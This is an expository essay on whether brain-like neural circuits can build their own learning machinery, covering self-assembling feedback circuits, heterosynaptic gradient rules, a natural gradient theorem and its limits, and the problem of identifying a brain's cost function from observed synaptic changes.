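Apart from evolution, a brain has no program that tries out learning rules between training runs. Qianli Liao, Liu Ziyin, Yulu Gan, Mark Harnett, Tomaso Poggio and others published a paper in *PNAS* in October 2026 in which a randomly connected network builds its own learning machinery. "The brain doesn't have an external designer or architect," Liao said in Michalowski (2026), *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*. He thinks neuroscientists should judge an artificial network by how much of itself it can organise, including the parts that adjust its connections.

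Liao, Ziyin and colleagues had already described a circuit of this kind in *Self-Assembly of a Biologically Plausible Learning Circuit* (2024). A forward stream of neurons turns an image into an answer, and a feedback stream carries errors back. Four sets of connections link neighbouring layers: one running forward, one running backward, and one in each direction between the streams. All four start with random strengths and change during learning. The streams don't need the same number of neurons, and the circuit learned best when the feedback stream was several times wider than the forward stream.

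A forward synapse changes by the activity of its sending neuron times the signal its receiving neuron gets from the feedback stream, minus a little decay. If the activity is 2 and the feedback signal is 0.5, their product is 1, and the synapse strengthens in proportion to that before the decay. The other connections also change by a product of two signals minus decay. No synapse has to compute a derivative or copy the strength of another.

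The network still has a cost function at the top, chosen by its designers. The signal that enters the feedback stream is the slope of this cost with respect to the outputs, with its sign reversed. With squared error as the cost, an output of 4 and a target of 6 give a signal of 4. The circuit then organises how the error spreads.

Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors*, compare the circuit with backpropagation on seven collections of images. These are some of the accuracies:

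| Images | Backpropagation | Fixed random feedback | Self-assembling circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50.4% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.4% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Chest X-rays (ChestMNIST) | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| Animals and vehicles (STL-10) | 41.0% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The circuit scored higher than backpropagation on six of the seven. But all these networks had a simple design that suits images poorly. Better designs trained with backpropagation get well over 90% on CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't show that the circuit could match backpropagation on harder tasks. Liao and colleagues also tried 64 combinations of learning rates for the circuit and used the best one.

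When only the forward connections could change, the network did little better than one with no nonlinear units. Letting the connections from the feedback stream to the forward stream change as well made the largest difference. Learning was also much worse when every neuron in a layer received the same feedback, which is consistent with the neuron-specific signals that Harnett's team found in mice.

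The mathematical result is that, once the connections between the streams have almost stopped changing, each update to the forward synapses is the gradient descent update multiplied by a matrix, minus the decay. The matrix comes from the connections from the feedback stream to the forward stream. Suppose one feedback neuron connects to two forward neurons with strengths 1 and 1, and a second connects to them with strengths 0 and 1. The matrix then has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). If gradient descent would change two synapses, one on each forward neuron, by 1 and −0.2, the circuit changes them by 0.8 and 0.6 before the decay. The second synapse changes in the wrong direction, but the cost still falls because the first synapse's change lowers it by more than the second's raises it.

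As with Lande's equation for natural selection, researchers could in principle measure the matrix first and then predict the changes. The weak point is the assumption that the connections between the streams barely change, because the experiments show that learning depends heavily on those connections changing. The assumption and the experiments are compatible if these connections change much more slowly than the forward ones, but Liao and colleagues leave the analysis of how everything changes together to future work.

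Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, argue that this circuit is one of very many examples. They consider any neuron that receives two kinds of signal at different times, with synapses that change by the product of the two and slowly decay. If the synapses for one signal settle, the neuron follows a gradient, either up or down the slope. The network learns only if its neurons all go in the same direction. Some circuits guarantee this, while others have to develop it. In simulations of 100 circuits, each missing a random 30% of its possible connections, the updates came to align with the gradient.

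The method worked even when neurons could produce only a few levels of output, so that the slope of their output was zero almost everywhere. Ordinary gradient descent could train only the last layer of such a network. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that computing gradients may be "extremely easy and common in nature". If so, the old objection that a brain could not possibly compute them is much weaker. But these circuits also receive an error signal from outside, so the result doesn't show that cost functions are common in nature.

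### Local cost functions

Even the connections between the streams have cost functions of a sort. Liao and colleagues note that the learning rules for the three sets of connections other than the forward one match gradient steps on local costs. Each cost is the squared distance between the connections and a target, which keeps changing and depends on the activity of nearby neurons.

Some well-known alternatives to backpropagation have explicit local costs. In predictive coding, each layer's cost is the squared difference between its activity and a neighbouring layer's prediction of it. In the forward-forward method, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer's cost favours high activity for real examples and low activity for fake ones.

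Describing a learning rule as lowering a local cost is informative only if the cost restricts what the rule can do. For example, any rule that moves a weight from 1 to 1.3 lowers the squared distance between the weight and 1.3. If we can reset the target at every step to the value the weight is about to take, every rule lowers a cost of this kind. The costs in predictive coding and the forward-forward method do restrict the rule, because they define in advance what each layer's activity should be like.

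### How to construct the matrix

The natural gradient theorem by Shoji and colleagues seems to explain why gradients appear so often. For any rule the theorem covers, the update equals minus a positive definite matrix times the cost's gradient. Such a matrix can change a vector's length and direction, but it always turns the vector by less than 90 degrees.

Shoji and colleagues give a recipe for the matrix. Call the direction of steepest descent y and the rule's update g. Multiplying the matching parts of y and g and adding up the results gives their dot product, y·g, which is positive whenever the update lowers the cost. The recipe first constructs a matrix M that turns g into y, and then inverts it to get the one that turns y into g:

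M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + the sum of uuᵀ

Here yyᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of y. The vectors u cover all the directions perpendicular to g, one vector for each. When M acts on g, the first part gives y and the second gives zero, because every u is perpendicular to g. The second part makes M positive in every other direction too.

Suppose a cost currently depends only on the first of two weights, so that y = (2, 0), while the rule raises both weights equally, so that g = (1, 1). The dot product is 2, and u can be (1, −1). The first part of M has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the second has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their sum, M, has the rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1), and it turns g into y. The inverse of M has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and it turns the steepest direction, (2, 0), into the actual update, (1, 1).

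The vector u could also be (10, −10), which gives a different matrix but the same update. Shoji and colleagues prove that every suitable matrix has this form. They also applied the method to a network that learned to recognise digits with fixed random feedback, and found matrices that relate its updates to those of backpropagation.

### What the theorem proves

The recipe requires someone to choose a cost first. The cost in the example depended only on the first weight. For another cost that depends only on the second weight, with y = (0, 2), the recipe gives a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 3), and the same update, (1, 1), is natural gradient descent on this cost too. The update is natural gradient descent on every cost that it lowers. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell which cost a rule follows, or whether the cost plays any part in producing the update.

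The cost also has to fall steadily, at least when averaged over a window of time. This excludes systems that cycle, such as a population playing rock-paper-scissors. The two-weight network with random feedback of −0.5 needs the averaging, because its squared error rose from 4 to 100 before it reached zero. But the window runs from the present into the future, so the averaged cost for a given setting of the weights depends on how the rule will change them next, which makes it partly a product of the rule it is supposed to explain.

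Shoji and colleagues extend the result to costs that change over time by treating time as another coordinate alongside the weights. The extended result covers almost any system. For example, a cost defined as minus the elapsed time falls steadily whatever the weights do, so even a system whose weights cycle through the same values performs natural gradient descent on it. Nobody would call that learning, and Shoji and colleagues have real measures of performance in mind, but the mathematics doesn't exclude it.

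The freedom to choose the matrix is another weakness. A very small random change to the weights is about as likely to lower a cost as to raise it, so about half of all random updates count as steps of natural gradient descent. The paper does provide a way to separate better cases from worse ones, by calculating how unevenly the matrix has to stretch space, as the ratio between the most and least stretched directions. For the best possible matrix, this ratio depends only on the angle between the update and the steepest direction.

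| Angle between the update and steepest descent | Smallest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1 |
| 45 degrees | 5.8 |
| 89 degrees | about 13,000 |

In a network with a million weights, a random downhill step is so nearly perpendicular to the gradient that its ratio is typically in the millions. If a learning rule had a ratio of 5 for some simple cost, that would be real evidence that it tracks that cost's gradient. The mere existence of a ratio only means that the cost is falling.

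One can avoid these problems by starting with the cost and deriving the rule from it. In *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025) penalize a learner at every moment for having a high cost and for changing its weights quickly, then calculate the path that minimizes the total penalty. A learner that discounts the future heavily should follow ordinary gradient descent. One that plans further ahead should build up momentum, and one whose weights also drift in ways it can't fully control should follow a rule that isn't a gradient.

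A learner that plans ahead may also have to raise its cost temporarily to leave a shallow minimum and reach a deeper one. So failing the strict test, or even letting the cost rise, doesn't show that a system has no cost function, because doing so may be the best way to lower the cost over time. Vastola and colleagues have to assume a cost, a geometry and a drift to derive each rule, but they make these assumptions first, and the resulting predictions could turn out wrong.

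### Whether observation can identify the cost function

Neuroscientists have to work backwards from the changes they observe in a brain to what those changes are for. In *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, Colin Bredenberg and Cristina Savin show that knowing where learning ends is not enough to identify the function being minimised. If a weight always settles at 3, the brain might be minimising (w − 3)², (w − 3)⁴, or any of infinitely many other functions whose minimum is at 3.

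Watching the weight on its way there can distinguish the two functions if the step size is constant. Between w = 1 and w = 2, the slope of the first function falls from 4 to 2 in size and the slope of the second from 32 to 4, so learning slows more sharply with the second. If the step size can vary with the weight, either function can produce any pattern of slowing. In this example with one weight, Shoji and colleagues' matrix reduces to the step size. Their theorem is so general because the matrix is free to vary, but that freedom also makes the cost impossible to identify.

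Different cost functions can also suggest different purposes for the same learning rule. Oja's neuron can be described as maximising the variance of its output, or as preserving as much information as possible about its two inputs. These descriptions are equivalent because reconstructing the inputs from the output gives an average squared error of 4 minus the variance. As the variance rises from 1.72 to 3, the error falls from 2.28 to 1. Both descriptions predict the same changes, so no recording of the neuron could show which is right.

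Bredenberg and Savin give a biological example. According to some theories, synapses change to balance the excitation and inhibition a neuron receives. More recent work suggests that this balance could be a by-product of learning to predict sensory input. Bredenberg and Savin also warn against objectives that are too flexible, such as "behave exactly as the brain does", which every observation would confirm and which would explain nothing. They would judge an objective by how simple it is and how many phenomena it explains.

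Some useful learning may not fit an objective. In the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, a Hebbian rule stores patterns that the network can later complete from a fragment. Bredenberg and Savin point out that the rule is useful because it creates stable patterns of activity, and that it doesn't directly minimise an objective. They also say the brain may be a set of systems whose goals only partly overlap, so that progress in one sets back another.

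In *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* (2023), Blake Richards and Konrad Kording argue that when a system changes in small steps, its performance improves only if the changes correlate with the gradient of that performance. Physiologists who study how changes at synapses help an animal have therefore been looking for ways to approximate a gradient, whether or not they used the word.

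This is convincing as advice on what to measure, and it has already led to specific predictions. Liao and colleagues list eight things experimenters could check: whether each of their four kinds of connection exists in the cortex, and whether each changes with experience. Their circuit needs all eight to be true, while fixed random feedback needs only three. They also predict that blocking changes in the connections from the feedback stream to the forward stream would make learning less efficient, even if the forward synapses could still change.

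The argument is weaker as evidence that the brain has a cost function, because calculating the correlation requires first choosing a measure of performance. Harnett's team knew which feedback each neuron should receive because they had set the task themselves. When nobody has set the cost, a fairer test would be to fit both the cost and the matrix to the changes in one task, then use them unadjusted to predict the changes in another.
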